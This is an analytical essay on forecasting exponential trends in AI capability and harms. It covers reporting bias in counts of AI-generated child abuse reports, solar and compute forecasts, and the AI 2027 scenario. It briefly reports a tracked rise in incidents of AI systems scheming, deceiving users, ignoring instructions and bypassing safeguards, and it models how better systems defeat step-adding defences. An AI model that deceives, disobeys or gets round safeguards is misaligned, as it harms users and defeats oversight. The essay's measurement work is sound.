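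Population size sets only the latest date by which an epidemic must stop growing. In Spain, growth stopped long before most people had been infected. Castro and colleagues could not predict whether it would, even with a model of how the infection spread, because the outcome depended on whether confinement crossed a threshold and on what the government would do next. Knowing the causes of growth helps most in predicting when it will slow if the limit can be measured and nobody is about to change the process.

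Neither condition holds for AI capability, because the time horizon has no known maximum and companies constantly change their methods. Conditional forecasts are still possible if we know what drives the growth. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses an earlier estimate that better algorithms account for 46% of the growth in time horizons (range 31% to 71%) and more computing power for the rest. If computing power stopped growing and algorithms kept improving at the same rate, the doubling time would lengthen from the 131 days seen since 2023 to about 285 days (range 185 to 423). Running out of money for data centres would therefore slow growth but not stop it. Growth could slow more than this, since researchers also need computing power to find better algorithms.

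Understanding what causes progress can also show where trends might differ between tasks. Newsroom America reports that reinforcement learning, which relies on checkable answers, is harder to apply where success is vague or slow to confirm, such as in choosing a new direction for research. This is a reason to expect progress on such work to plateau earlier, which researchers can test by measuring it separately from programming and mathematics.

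AI companies hold the best evidence on causes. METR's investigators at Anthropic were confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the recent acceleration, Infobae reports. They attributed about 80% of it to the use of AI in the company's own research, though they consider this figure very uncertain. If it is roughly right, the feedback that Ord describes has begun to affect the pace, which makes further acceleration more likely than one would expect from the curve alone. The investigators also looked for obstacles in algorithms, computing power and training data, and changed their view of these several times during the eleven weeks. Anthropic removed this analysis from the published report, thezvi notes, so outsiders cannot use it to judge how long the growth will last.

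## How much of the growth in reported AI harms is real?

Researchers who measure AI capability choose the tasks and run the tests themselves. Data on AI harms mostly come from people and companies that happen to notice something and report it, so the number of reported harms can double while the actual amount of harm stays the same.

### Two growth rates in one number

If N is the number of harmful events in a period and q is the share of them that someone notices and reports, the number of reports is

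R = N · q

The growth rates of the two factors add up, as they did for use and harm per use. In terms of doubling times,

1/T(R) = 1/T(N) + 1/T(q)

If harmful events double every twelve months and the share of them that is reported doubles every four, reports double every three months. An analyst who sees only the reports will conclude that harm grew 16-fold in a year when it doubled.

Underreporting does not distort the trend as long as the share of events reported stays constant. If that share is always 1%, the count is a hundred times too low every year but has the right doubling time. A rising share can produce only limited growth in the count, because it cannot exceed 100%. From 1% it can double fewer than seven times, and from 50% only once. If the count doubles more times than that, the number of events must be growing, provided that the definition of an event stays the same and the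 reports are true, since the number of false reports has no such limit.

A new reporter or a new legal duty to report usually raises the share of events that gets reported in a single step. Suppose events double every year and a new law triples the share that companies report. Reports rise sixfold that year, as if they were doubling every 4.6 months, and then go back to doubling every year. Monthly data would show the step, but two annual totals look the same whether the growth was steady or sudden.

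Reports of child sex trafficking rose sharply in the United States after the REPORT Act of 2024 required online companies to report trafficking and online enticement as well as abuse images. The reports go to the CyberTipline, run by the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC). HSToday's *Surge in Online Crimes Against Children Driven by AI* (2025) gives 5,976 trafficking reports for the first half of 2024 and 62,891 for the first half of 2025, which implies a doubling time of 3.5 months. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* gives a 323% rise between the full years, a doubling time of 5.8 months. The slower full-year growth is consistent with a one-time jump caused by the law, because part of 2024 already came after it. NCMEC considers the new numbers a more realistic picture of trafficking, and it is probably right, but the change in the law also made the growth in reports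 a less accurate measure of the growth in trafficking.

### From 4,700 reports to 1.5 million

NCMEC began to track reports involving generative AI in January 2023. The table uses the totals in NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)*.

| Year | Reports | Growth over the year | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 4,700 | | |
| 2024 | 67,000 | 14-fold | 3.1 months |
| 2025, as first published | 1.5 million | 22-fold | 2.7 months |
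| 2025, without Amazon AI Services | about 400,000 | 6-fold | 4.7 months |

Amazon AI Services submitted 1.1 million of the 2025 reports, and none of them contained information the police could act on. Amazon found the material by scanning data from the public web before training its models on it. NDTV Profit's *Amazon Found High Volume Of Child Sex Abuse Material* (2026) quotes the company as saying that none of these reports concerned AI-generated material. They were included in the AI total because NCMEC's category covers photographs of real victims that a company finds in its training data, as well as AI-generated images and sexual conversations with chatbots.

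Most of the reports were also wrong. Amazon later had people review the 1,098,047 reports from its training data, found that 99.6% were false positives, and retracted all but 4,376. A later version of NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* gives the 2025 total as "more than 400,000".

Before the correction, HSToday wrote that AI-related reports had risen from 6,835 in the first half of 2024 to 440,419 in the first half of 2025, doubling every two months, and attributed the rise to growing misuse of AI to create explicit or fake images. But only about 400,000 reports remain for all of 2025 after the correction, so the half-year figure must have included tens of thousands of Amazon's reports, and probably far more.

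The remaining doubling time of 4.7 months is also an unreliable measure of growth in abuse. A sixfold rise in reports could mean that abuse doubled while the share reported tripled, or that abuse did not grow at all. Reporting certainly had room to improve. Between 2023 and 2025, NCMEC's staff identified more than 158,000 images and videos as AI-generated, while the companies that submitted the files had flagged only about 11,000, although the report form has had an option for this since October 2023. If companies learned to identify these files as well as NCMEC's staff do, the number flagged would rise 14-fold even if the number of AI-generated files stayed the same.

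It is tempting to look for a better figure in the groups into which NCMEC divides the 2025 reports:

- more than 7,000 concern users who generated or possessed AI abuse material
- more than 30,000 concern users who uploaded a file and tried to generate such material with text prompts
- more than 145,000 concern users who used AI on an abuse file without text prompts

Together these make up the 182,000 reports about offenders that NCMEC highlights in its annual report. Neither this total nor the 7,000 can be validly compared with the 67,000 reports of 2024, because the 2024 figure includes every kind of report with a link to AI, and NCMEC has not published the same breakdown for that year. Comparing the 182,000 would give a doubling time of about eight months, while comparing the 7,000 would suggest that abuse fell by 90%. The groups are also incomplete. NCMEC first counted 133,000 reports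 for 2025 that did not make clear how the offender had used AI, and later raised this to more than 200,000. Better-completed forms could put many such reports into the other groups in 2026, making those groups appear to grow.

### A fast-growing part of a slow total

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British hotline, has its own analysts assess each image and video, so false reports are less likely to inflate its figures. In 2025 it found 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos of child sexual abuse, 14% more than the year before, according to IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026). At that pace the total would take more than five years to double. Over the same year the number of videos rose from 13 to 3,443, doubling about every six weeks.

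Both figures are correct because the total's growth is the average of its parts' growth, weighted by their starting size. Videos made up 0.2% of the 2024 total, and their 265-fold increase added 49 percentage points to its growth. Still images made up the other 99.8% and fell by about 35%, which subtracted 35 points and left overall growth of 14%. By the end of the year, videos were 43% of the total.

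Videos became visible within a year because they grew so fast. A part that doubles every three months can stay hidden for longer. In this invented example, everything else stays constant:

| Year | Fast-growing part | Everything else | Total | Growth of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 9,990 | 10,000 | |
| 1 | 160 | 9,990 | 10,150 | 1.5% |
| 2 | 2,560 | 9,990 | 12,550 | 24% |
| 3 | 40,960 | 9,990 | 50,950 | 306% |

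In year 1, the total gives an official no reason to look more closely, although the fast-growing part has already doubled four times. To notice this growth early, someone has to count that part separately from the start. That is difficult when nobody knows yet which part will grow, and tracking more categories produces more false alarms by chance.

Chance does not explain the rise in videos. Given random variation, a count of 13 could come from a year in which the typical number was anywhere from 7 to 22, but even a rise from 22 would be more than seven doublings. A stronger reason for caution is that a few new offenders could account for much of the increase if they produce many videos of the same child, as the IWF notes some creators do with images. Still, real growth is likely because the technology improved. IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Videos* describes the first fully synthetic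 example, from 2024, as little more than a choppy succession of photos. By 2025 the hotline was finding photorealistic videos.

The fall in still images is harder to believe. Analysts used to recognise AI images partly by their polished look, but IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* reports that this stopped working in 2025, when many began to resemble ordinary photographs. Analysts may therefore have missed more of them. The IWF recorded 449,298 criminal images that year and classed 4,586 of them, about 1%, as AI-generated. If 1% of the rest were also AI-generated, the true number of AI images was almost twice the official one. Better technology can lower q and hide growth, so reporting errors do not always exaggerate a trend.

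In October 2026 the IWF announced that it had found 6,310 AI-generated images of child sexual abuse in the first half of the year, about 40% more than in all of 2025, according to bdnews24.com's *AI-generated child sexual abuse images in first half of 2026* (2026). The monthly rate was therefore about 2.8 times as high, which implies a doubling time of six months, measured from the middle of one period to the middle of the other. But 2025 was a low year for still images, and the doubling time measured from 2024 is about two years. The Free Press Journal's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026) adds that the new figures cover only still images, so they leave out the material that grew fastest in 2025.

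### Counting news stories and posts

General counts of AI incidents depend even more on who reports them. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) point out in *Scheming in the wild* that incident databases draw heavily on news reports, which favour novel and emotional stories, and that an incident can take months to appear. Atherton (2026) reports in *AI Incident Roundup* that the AI Incident Database, a public collection, added 148 entries from May to July 2026. That is about 49 a month, but entries are numbered in the order editors add them, so a rise could mean only that the editors had caught up on older cases. Sorting cases by the date of the event instead makes the latest months look too low, because some of their incidents have not been added yet, and this can make an acceleration look like a slowdown.

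The OECD's count of AI incidents is closer to a measure of press coverage than of harm, because its monitor takes incidents from news articles. In March 2026, OECD's *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (2026) recorded nearly 700 cases of AI systems ignoring instructions or deceiving users as a single incident. In August, OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026) did the same with more than 300 further cases. About a thousand cases therefore added two incidents to the count, fewer than ten minor mishaps would have added if each had made the news separately.

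Both entries come from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank where Shaffer Shane and colleagues track scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that an AI system's users or developers did not intend. They searched the social network X for posts that mentioned AI systems and scheming and included a screenshot or a link to a chat. From 183,420 transcripts, they identified 698 separate incidents between October 2025 and March 2026, each scoring at least 5 out of 9 for strength of evidence. The incidents include scheming in the strict sense and related behaviour, such as openly disobeying an instruction.

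Monthly incidents rose 4.9-fold from the first month to the last, a doubling time of 2.2 months. The increase is statistically significant, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, but it could still reflect a change in reporting. To check for this, the researchers also counted posts that discussed scheming, and these rose 1.7-fold. Relative to those posts, incidents rose 2.9-fold, a doubling time of 3.3 months.

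This check is useful, and few incident counts include one. But the number of posts is an imperfect measure of attention because real incidents also cause people to post about scheming, so dividing by it can remove some of the real growth. The check also doesn't account for how much people used AI agents. If use rose 2.9-fold over the same months, the systems misbehaved no more often per task than before, although the total harm still grew.

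The same project counted more than 300 incidents in July 2026, almost twice as many as in June, and more than 1,600 so far that year, according to Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026). If that total runs to the end of July, January to May averaged about 230 incidents a month, so June was unusually low and July was only about a third above the earlier average.

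For an incident to enter this count, someone must notice it, realise that it matters and post it on X. The share of incidents reported is the product of the probabilities of these three steps, so it doubles if each step becomes 26% more likely. Most of the people who posted the 2026 cases were software developers, and news about misbehaving AI agents could easily make them more watchful. The project's team thinks the count misses many incidents. It surely does, but we can't infer from this whether the share it misses is changing.

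### Separating harm from reporting

The most direct remedy is constant-effort sampling, which means searching the same places equally hard, with the same definition, in every period. A hotline could have analysts check a fixed number of randomly chosen reports each month. If 50 involved AI abuse in one month and 100 in a later one, the share would have doubled, with a 95% interval from 1.4 to 2.8. Analysts would have to sample each reporter separately, or a surge of reports from one, like Amazon's, would make up most of the sample. Shaffer Shane and colleagues' method could work the same way if they kept the search terms fixed and scored old and new posts with the same program.

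Repeated surveys do something similar, because they also reach people who would never file a report, but they are scarce. IBTimes UK reports in *AI-Linked Child Sexual Abuse Reports Explode by More Than 8,400%* (2026) that Childlight, a child-safety research institute, found representative survey data on both online and offline abuse in only 22 of 103 countries and areas. Small samples also miss rare harms. A random check of a thousand videos in 2024 would probably have found none of the IWF's 13, so broad searches are still needed to discover new problems, even though they measure the growth of those problems badly.

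Dividing the number of reported harms by a denominator helps if the denominator fits the question. Dividing by the number of reports examined corrects for how much effort went into looking for harms, while dividing by the number of people using AI, or of tasks done with it, gives the risk per user or per task. The uncorrected count still matters to the police, who have to deal with every case whatever the rate.

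Analysts also need to track NCMEC's data separately for each reporter. Just over 300 companies submitted reports in 2025, and five of them submitted more than three-quarters of the 21.3 million reports of all kinds, so one company's new scanning software can change the national trend. A planner can calculate growth using only companies that reported in both years being compared. When a category's definition changes, someone should keep counting under the old definition for at least a year.

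Another check is to compare independent series, which should rise together if the harm is growing. In 2025, NCMEC's AI reports rose sixfold even without Amazon's, while the IWF's total rose by 14%. The two organisations count different things, but such a large gap suggests that changes in reporting or recognition account for most of the change in at least one series. The 2026 figures agree more. According to the Free Press Journal, children made 420 reports about faked explicit images of themselves through Report Remove, a service that helps them block such images, compared with 397 in all of 2025. The IWF's count of new images also rose, but it is unclear whether the two grew at the same rate without knowing the exact period the 420 reports cover.

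Several headlines may also draw on the same data series. Childlight's figure of an 8,400% rise in AI-linked reports between 2023 and 2025 comes from NCMEC's count, and the researchers warn that changes in detection and reporting may have contributed to the rise. The OECD's two entries likewise add no evidence beyond the Centre for Long-Term Resilience's figures.

Analysts can estimate the reporting share, q, by comparing independent collections. If one organisation has found 30 of the 100 incidents on another's list, it probably finds about 30% of all such incidents. If it finds 60 of 100 the next year, its reporting share has doubled, and an analyst should subtract one doubling from the growth in its count. This works only if neither list copies from the other and both have a similar chance of finding each kind of incident, which is rarely true of AI harms.

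### Acting on imperfect counts

People who work with victims can fairly reply that clean data may come too late. The annual count of videos rose from 13 in 2024, which could have seemed too few to mean anything, to 3,443 the next year. Victims also need help however fast the harm is growing, and NCMEC knows of more than 275 direct victims of AI-generated abuse material identified in 2024 and 2025 alone.

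This is a good argument for measures that are worthwhile at any plausible growth rate. The IWF wants the law to require companies to test and safeguard their models before release, and the case for that does not depend on whether reports double every three months or every eight. Planning capacity, however, requires an estimate of the growth rate. If the original 22-fold growth had continued for another year, NCMEC would have had to prepare for more than 33 million AI-related reports in 2026, more than it received about all forms of exploitation in 2025. Without Amazon's reports, the same calculation gives 2.4 million.

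A planner can avoid the larger error with imperfect data. Splitting the half-year figures by company would have exposed the problem before Amazon had reviewed any images.

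## How does extrapolating a trend mislead, even when the trend is real?

Amazon's mistaken reports produced a trend in AI harms that was mostly false. Forecasters have also badly misjudged trends that nobody disputes, such as the growth of solar power or the fall in South Korea's birth rate. They had good data but made wrong assumptions about what would happen next or what the growth would lead to.

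### Solar power

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, publishes the World Energy Outlook every year. In the editions from 2002 to 2010, it projected that the world would add between 1 and 5 gigawatts of solar power in 2015. The world added 50, according to *Why does the IEA keep getting renewables wrong?* (2017), an article on Greenpeace's news site, Unearthed.

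Koomey, in *A quick investigation of solar PV projections in the International Energy Agency’s World Energy Outlook*, describes how each edition started from the latest installation figures and then held yearly installations constant. When yearly installations grew, the next edition started from the higher figure and again projected no further growth.

Yearly additions rose from 50 GW in 2015 to 634 GW in 2025, doubling about every 2.7 years. At that pace, a forecast that holds additions constant is too low by a factor of 1.3 after one year, 3.6 after five and 13 after ten. A forecaster who updates the starting point every year and checks only the next year's figure will find the error tolerable and may never correct the assumption of constant additions.

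The IEA replied to its critics that these scenarios showed where existing policies would lead and were not forecasts. The distinction is fair, but policies kept changing in solar power's favour, so a scenario that froze them was likely to be too low. The agency's shorter-term forecasts also needed large corrections. Carbon Brief's *Exceptional new normal* (2021) notes that the IEA's forecast of new renewable power for 2021 rose by nearly 40% within a year, partly because the pandemic did less damage than the agency had expected.

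Lopez, Keiner and Breyer of LUT University in Finland compared the outlooks from 1993 to 2022 with what happened. They report in pv magazine that the projections of total energy demand, which grows slowly, were largely accurate, while those for solar power, which doubled every few years, were far too low. Even the most ambitious scenario of 2022 had yearly solar additions peaking at 657 GW in 2040, but they had already reached 593 GW in 2024.

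Then solar growth did stop, at least for a while. Øvrebø's *Kina-brems gir fall i ny solkraft* (2026) reports that the IEA now expects additions to fall by 14% in 2026, to 547 GW. China had replaced fixed tariffs for solar power with competitive auctions, and its new installations fell by 55% in the first nine months of the year, according to Infobae's *La capacidad de renovables subirá un 57 % entre 2026-2031* (2026). Nobody could have predicted this decision from the earlier growth trend. BloombergNEF cut its forecast from 649 GW in August to 556 GW by November.

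The IEA's 2025 outlook included a scenario in which solar additions stall at about their 2024 level, pv magazine reports, and that projection therefore looks accurate so far. But someone who predicts a plateau every year will be right in the year it comes, so this one success is little evidence that the method works.

Slowing growth was some warning of the fall. RenewEconomy's *The solar age is firmly established* (2026) reports that yearly additions grew 85% in 2023, 32% in 2024 and 12% in 2025, so the doubling time lengthened from just over one year to six. A chart of additions alone showed a new record in each of those years. The slowdown does not show whether additions have reached a ceiling, and forecasts for 2030 differ. The IEA expects 632 GW, almost exactly the 2025 figure, while the trade association SolarPower Europe expects 864 GW. Lopez et al., who had documented forecasts that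 were too low, expected the market to reach 1,000 GW a year between 2025 and 2030, which may prove too high.

### Birth rates

A quantity that falls by the same percentage every year also follows an exponential, and forecasters may expect it to level off sooner than it does. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of United Nations projections for countries with falling birth rates. Births kept falling at a constant rate, but each new projection assumed that the decline was about to slow.

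Do the Math's *Whiff After Whiff* (2024) compares UN projections made since 2010 with what happened in the six countries where the number of children per woman fell most between 2010 and 2019. The projections match poorly, but the choice of countries makes this almost inevitable. If the UN's projections were equally likely to be too high or too low across 200 countries, the six with the steepest falls would still be countries where it had expected too many births. A fair test would include every country, or choose countries using only what people knew in 2010. Lists of famous forecasting failures have the same weakness, because people rarely write about a plateau that came when forecast.

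South Korea's fertility rate has fallen to about 0.7 children per woman, at which each generation is roughly a third the size of the one before. Even assuming that the rate will recover, the UN projects that the population will fall from 52 million to 22 million by 2100, according to Our World in Data's *South Korea’s population is set to shrink* (2026). Alexander thinks that the decline in fertility may have ended in 2025. If so, the UN correctly expected the rate to stop falling but was wrong for years about when it would.

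### Growth that nobody could pay for

In 2018, OpenAI reported in *AI and Compute* that the computing power used in the largest AI training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. That computing power had grown 300,000-fold between AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition system, and AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 Go-playing program. Had that pace continued, it would have grown 11.5-fold every year.

Epoch AI later collected data on many more models. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla et al., 2022) put the doubling time of training compute since about 2010 at roughly six months, and Epoch AI's 2024 estimate of four- to fivefold growth a year is about the same rate. OpenAI's line was too steep partly because it ended at AlphaGo Zero, which used far more computing power than most models of its time.

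GPT-4 came out 65 months after AlphaGo Zero. At one doubling every 3.4 months, the compute used in the largest training run would have grown about 570,000-fold in that time. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 is about 130 times OpenAI's figure for AlphaGo Zero, so the extrapolation was too high by a factor of more than 4,000.

Calculating the cost would have exposed the problem in 2018. OpenAI thought the hardware for the largest runs cost a few million dollars. Suppose it cost $5 million in late 2017 and chips delivered 35% more computing power per dollar each year. On OpenAI's trend, the cost would then have risen 8.5-fold a year, to about $220 billion by late 2022 and $16 trillion by late 2024, more than half of annual US output. A rough estimate of the largest affordable budget is enough for this calculation, because a tenfold error changes the date when the cost exceeds the budget by only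 about a year.

OpenAI warned that cost would eventually limit the trend and that past growth could not show how long it would last. Cost did slow the growth in computing power, but training runs still grew 130-fold, so someone who dismissed the trend as unaffordable would also have been wrong.

### Uncertainty that grows with distance

A single projected line gives no idea of how wrong it might be. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, developed a way to put a range around it. They describe the cost of a technology as a random walk with drift:

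yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ

Here yₜ is the natural logarithm of the cost in year t, μ is the average yearly change, and nₜ is a random shock with standard deviation K. When analysts fit a straight line, they usually assume the readings scatter around it and an unusually good year has no effect on later ones. In a random walk, each year starts where the last one ended, so the shocks accumulate.

The forecaster averages the last m yearly changes to estimate μ and extends the trend from the latest value. After τ years, the expected squared error, in units of the estimated K², is

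(m − 1)/(m − 3) · (τ + τ²/m)

The τ in the bracket is the accumulated effect of future shocks, which would remain even if the forecaster knew μ exactly. The τ²/m comes from the error in estimating μ, and it becomes the larger term when forecasting more than m years ahead. The fraction in front accounts for estimating K from the same short record.

The next table applies the formula to a technology that, like solar panels in Farmer and Lafond's data, gets about 10% cheaper every year and has a K of 0.15. A typical error of 2 means the actual price is likely to be about twice or half the forecast.

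| Years ahead | Expected fall in price (factor) | Typical error, m = 5 | Typical error, m = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 2.7 | 3.2 | 1.9 |
| 20 | 7.4 | 8.3 | 2.9 |

A forecaster with only five yearly changes to work from cannot be confident that the price will fall at all, because the typical forecast error is larger than the expected fall, however far ahead the forecast goes.

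Farmer and Lafond tested the model on 53 technologies, from transistors to beer. Starting from each past year, they used only the five most recent yearly changes to forecast costs up to 20 years ahead, then compared the 6,391 forecasts with actual costs. The errors grew the further ahead they forecast, much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. Good and bad years tended to come in runs, so the shocks cancelled out less than the simple model assumes. Once the researchers allowed for this, the predicted errors matched the actual ones, though they had chosen the strength of the effect to produce that match. The forecasts showed no significant bias up to 11 years ahead, but beyond that, actual progress was slightly slower than forecast.

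The result is encouraging for extrapolation, since abrupt changes in trend were not common or large enough to make the forecasts useless. But the researchers had dropped 13 of their original 66 technologies because their costs showed no statistically significant improvement over the whole record. One of these was nuclear power, which became more expensive. A forecaster in its early years would not have known to leave it out, and for decades experts underestimated its cost in the United States by a factor of about three.

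Checking a time trend against an experience curve, which predicts cost from the total amount produced instead of from the date, gives limited reassurance. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) finds that in the vast majority of cases the errors of the two methods are similar in size and in the same direction, so both may well be wrong even when they agree.

In a random walk, the estimate of μ depends only on the first and last values, so extra readings in between do not improve it. If AI progress followed a random walk, testing more models within the same two years would reduce measurement error but would not otherwise make the slope more certain. Farmer and Lafond also found that faster-improving technologies have larger shocks, with K equal to about three-quarters of a typical year's progress. If METR's time horizon behaved the same way, a forecast three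 years ahead based on five yearly changes would typically be off by more than two years' worth of progress. This is only a rough indication of how wide the range might be, because nobody has tested the relation on time horizons, which have grown far faster than any cost in the data fell.

### More code, few extra releases

An accurate forecast of AI capability can still mislead someone who uses it to predict something else, such as adoption. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026) cites a Census Bureau survey in which the share of US firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months. At that rate, the share would take 28 months to double. The time horizon doubles about twice in eight months, so a planner who expected adoption to grow as fast would have forecast 72%.

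Revenue grew much faster. Sherwood News puts OpenAI's annualised revenue at $6 billion in 2024 and over $20 billion in 2025, and The Business Times reported more than $40 billion in August 2026. Revenue therefore doubled roughly every seven months. In late September, Axios cited unnamed sources for a figure near $70 billion. If both reports were accurate, revenue would have jumped by an implausible amount in seven weeks.

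The two measures differ because the survey counts a firm once, whether one employee occasionally asks a chatbot for help or AI agents write most of its software. Revenue also depends on how heavily existing customers use AI, on sales outside the United States and on prices. An official planning retraining programmes might need the share of firms, while someone estimating electricity demand would learn more from revenue or, better, from the amount of computing customers use.

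Heavy use does not guarantee results either. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no corresponding rise in downloads, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). A likely reason is that writing code is only part of producing software. If coding takes up a share s of the work and AI makes it a times as fast, output rises by a factor of

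1 / (1 − s + s/a)

This is Amdahl's law, which computer engineers use to calculate how much a faster component speeds up a whole machine. If coding becomes 2.8 times as fast (a = 2.8) and releases rise by 30%, the law implies that coding was 36% of the work. Even instant coding would then raise releases by only 56%, no matter how long coding speed had been doubling.

The figure of 36% is rough, because 180% was the largest effect in the study and developers may write code they never intend to release. The limit holds only while people do the rest of the work at the old speed. If AI also becomes able to review, test and plan software, output could rise quickly after years in which better coding barely increased it.

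### When a complete task comes within reach

Harm can behave similarly, because many harmful acts succeed only if every part does. Suppose an attack on a computer network takes n steps, and an AI system gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others. The whole attack then succeeds with probability pⁿ. In the table, the error rate per step halves with each row.

| Errors per step | Number of steps at which success is 50% | Success on a 10-step task | Success on a 100-step task |
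|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7 | 35% | 0.003% |
| 5% | 14 | 60% | 0.6% |
| 2.5% | 27 | 78% | 8% |
| 1.25% | 55 | 88% | 28% |
| 0.63% | 111 | 94% | 53% |
| 0.31% | 221 | 97% | 73% |

The second column works like a time horizon and doubles in every row, with no sudden jump in ability. But if attackers make a thousand attempts at the 100-step task in each period, almost certainly all will fail in the first, while about six will succeed in the second, 80 in the third and 280 in the fourth. Someone who counts only completed attacks would see no sign of the threat in the first period, and then a rapid rise to a crisis.

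A modest change in method can have the same effect. If a system that makes errors on 10% of steps learns to notice each error and retry the step once, it fails on 1% of steps. Its chance of completing 100 steps rises from 0.003% to 37%, even though each attempt is still just as likely to fail.

In real attacks, some steps are much harder than others, and one hard step can block an attack even when the system is nearly perfect at the rest. A failure can also alert the defenders and rule out a second try. Even so, testing how many steps a system completes before it fails can give planners earlier warning than waiting for complete attacks.

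The same arithmetic applies to defences that add steps to an attack. Ten extra steps reduce the chance of success by 40% if the system has a 5% error rate per step, but by only 3% if the rate is 0.31%. A safeguard that worked well in last year's tests may therefore be almost useless against a better model.

### Warnings that people heed

Sometimes a forecast turns out wrong because people believed it. In September 2014, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention projected that Liberia and Sierra Leone would have about 550,000 reported Ebola cases by 20 January 2015 if there were no further measures and people did not change their behaviour (Meltzer et al., *Estimating the Future Number of Cases in the Ebola Epidemic*, 2014). By the time the epidemic ended in 2016, the two countries had reported about 25,000.

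The CDC published a second projection, in which the epidemic would nearly end by the same date if about 70% of patients were in treatment centres or other settings where they were unlikely to infect anyone. Governments and aid organisations then sent help on a large scale. Judging the CDC by the 550,000 figure alone would be unfair, because people acted on its warning.

But the response explains only part of the difference. Cases in Liberia were already falling before most of the American-built treatment centres opened, as communities isolated the sick and changed how they buried the dead. People react to an epidemic whether or not anyone publishes a forecast, so it was probably unrealistic to assume they would carry on as before. Both the response and these changes in behaviour kept cases below the forecast, and it is hard to say how much each contributed.

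The same problem will arise with AI. If a company delays a model because a forecaster warns that it could help criminals hack hospitals, and no hospital is attacked, the forecaster will look alarmist. One remedy is to forecast something that the delay does not change, such as the model's score on a hacking test before release. If the score matches the forecast, the forecaster was right about the model's capability, even though nobody can observe the attacks that the delay may have prevented.

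People can also help a forecast come true by planning around it. Chip manufacturers used Moore's law, the prediction that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years, as a timetable for their research. The law's long success is therefore weaker evidence for extrapolating other trends than it seems.

### How AI 2027 has done so far

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario of how AI systems could take over AI research during 2027 and soon far surpass humans. The group presented 2027 as a plausible date, not its median forecast, but the scenario is specific enough to check.

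In early 2026, the group graded its own predictions for 2025. The quantities it had forecast were advancing at about 65% of the predicted pace, while most of the events it had described were on schedule. For example, the scenario had AI systems scoring 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software problems, by mid-2025, but OpenAI's GPT-5 scored about 75% that August. The scenario also predicts a "superhuman coder", an AI system that can do any coding task as well as a leading company's best engineer, only much faster and more cheaply. It arrives in March 2027, 23 months after publication. At 65% of the pace, it would take 35 months and arrive in about March 2028. This simple adjustment doesn't account for any later change of pace, such as the acceleration METR found at Anthropic.

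The timeline model behind the scenario has attracted more serious criticism. One version extended METR's time horizons until they were long enough for a superhuman coder, and gave a large weight to superexponential growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. A physicist who blogs as titotal objected that neither theory nor data justified this curve and that many other curves fit the same past data.

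If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the curve reaches infinity after 45 months. Starting from a horizon of 15 minutes, it reaches ten years of full-time work in about 37 months. Starting from 15 nanoseconds, which is 60 billion times shorter, it takes only eight months longer. The date therefore depends mainly on the assumed 10%, and measurements of today's AI have little influence on it.

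*Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* concedes several errors. Corrections prompted by titotal and another critic moved one forecaster's median date for a superhuman coder from August 2027 to November 2029 and reduced the chance of one by the end of 2027 from about 55% to 30%. Fixing a single bug accounted for nine months of the shift. The response argues that this is normal in a young field and that an explicit model is still better than intuition alone. That seems right, since critics can find bugs in an explicit model, but a median that moves by more than two years after a few corrections should not determine anyone's plans.

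The group still argues that growth must become superexponential before AI can beat people at tasks of every length, because steady doubling never reaches an infinite time horizon. This reasoning is sound for a horizon measured in human working time, but it doesn't show when the doubling times will start to shrink or by how much.

METR's latest estimate of the doubling time, 3.6 months, doesn't show which curve is right either, because it falls between the two. Leaving aside the model's separate allowance for AI speeding up research, the doubling time would have fallen to about 2.5 months by November 2026 on the superexponential curve and stayed at 4.5 months on the exponential one.

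## How much time is there between noticing growth and its saturation?

Whether AI capability doubles every 4.5 months or every 2.5 matters to planners because it determines how long they have to act. The lead time is the time between noticing growth and its reaching a harmful level or saturating. While growth is exponential, it is

lead time = T · log₂(H / y)

where y is the level at which someone notices the growth and H is the harmful level. Suppose a bank's fraud team notices AI-generated scam calls at 100 a month and cannot cope with more than 1,600. That is four doublings away, or 16 months if the calls double every four months. Noticing them at 50 a month would have given the team only four months more. But if the calls really double every two months, the team has eight months instead of 16.

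High levels take longer to reach on an S-curve. The logistic formula gives the time from a share a of the ceiling to a share b as

T · log₂(b(1 − a) / (a(1 − b)))

Going from 10% to 90% of the ceiling takes 6.3 initial doubling times, twice as long as it would if growth stayed exponential. The months in the table assume an initial doubling time of four months.

| Share of ceiling when noticed | Time to 50% of ceiling | Time to 90% of ceiling |
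|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6.6 T (27 months) | 9.8 T (39 months) |
| 5% | 4.2 T (17 months) | 7.4 T (30 months) |
| 10% | 3.2 T (13 months) | 6.3 T (25 months) |
| 25% | 1.6 T (6 months) | 4.8 T (19 months) |

The last column applies only if the harm comes near the ceiling. If the harm comes at half the ceiling, someone who notices the growth at 10% has about a year to act.

Part of the lead time goes on the response itself:

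time to spare = lead time − (data delay + confirmation + decision + action + effect)

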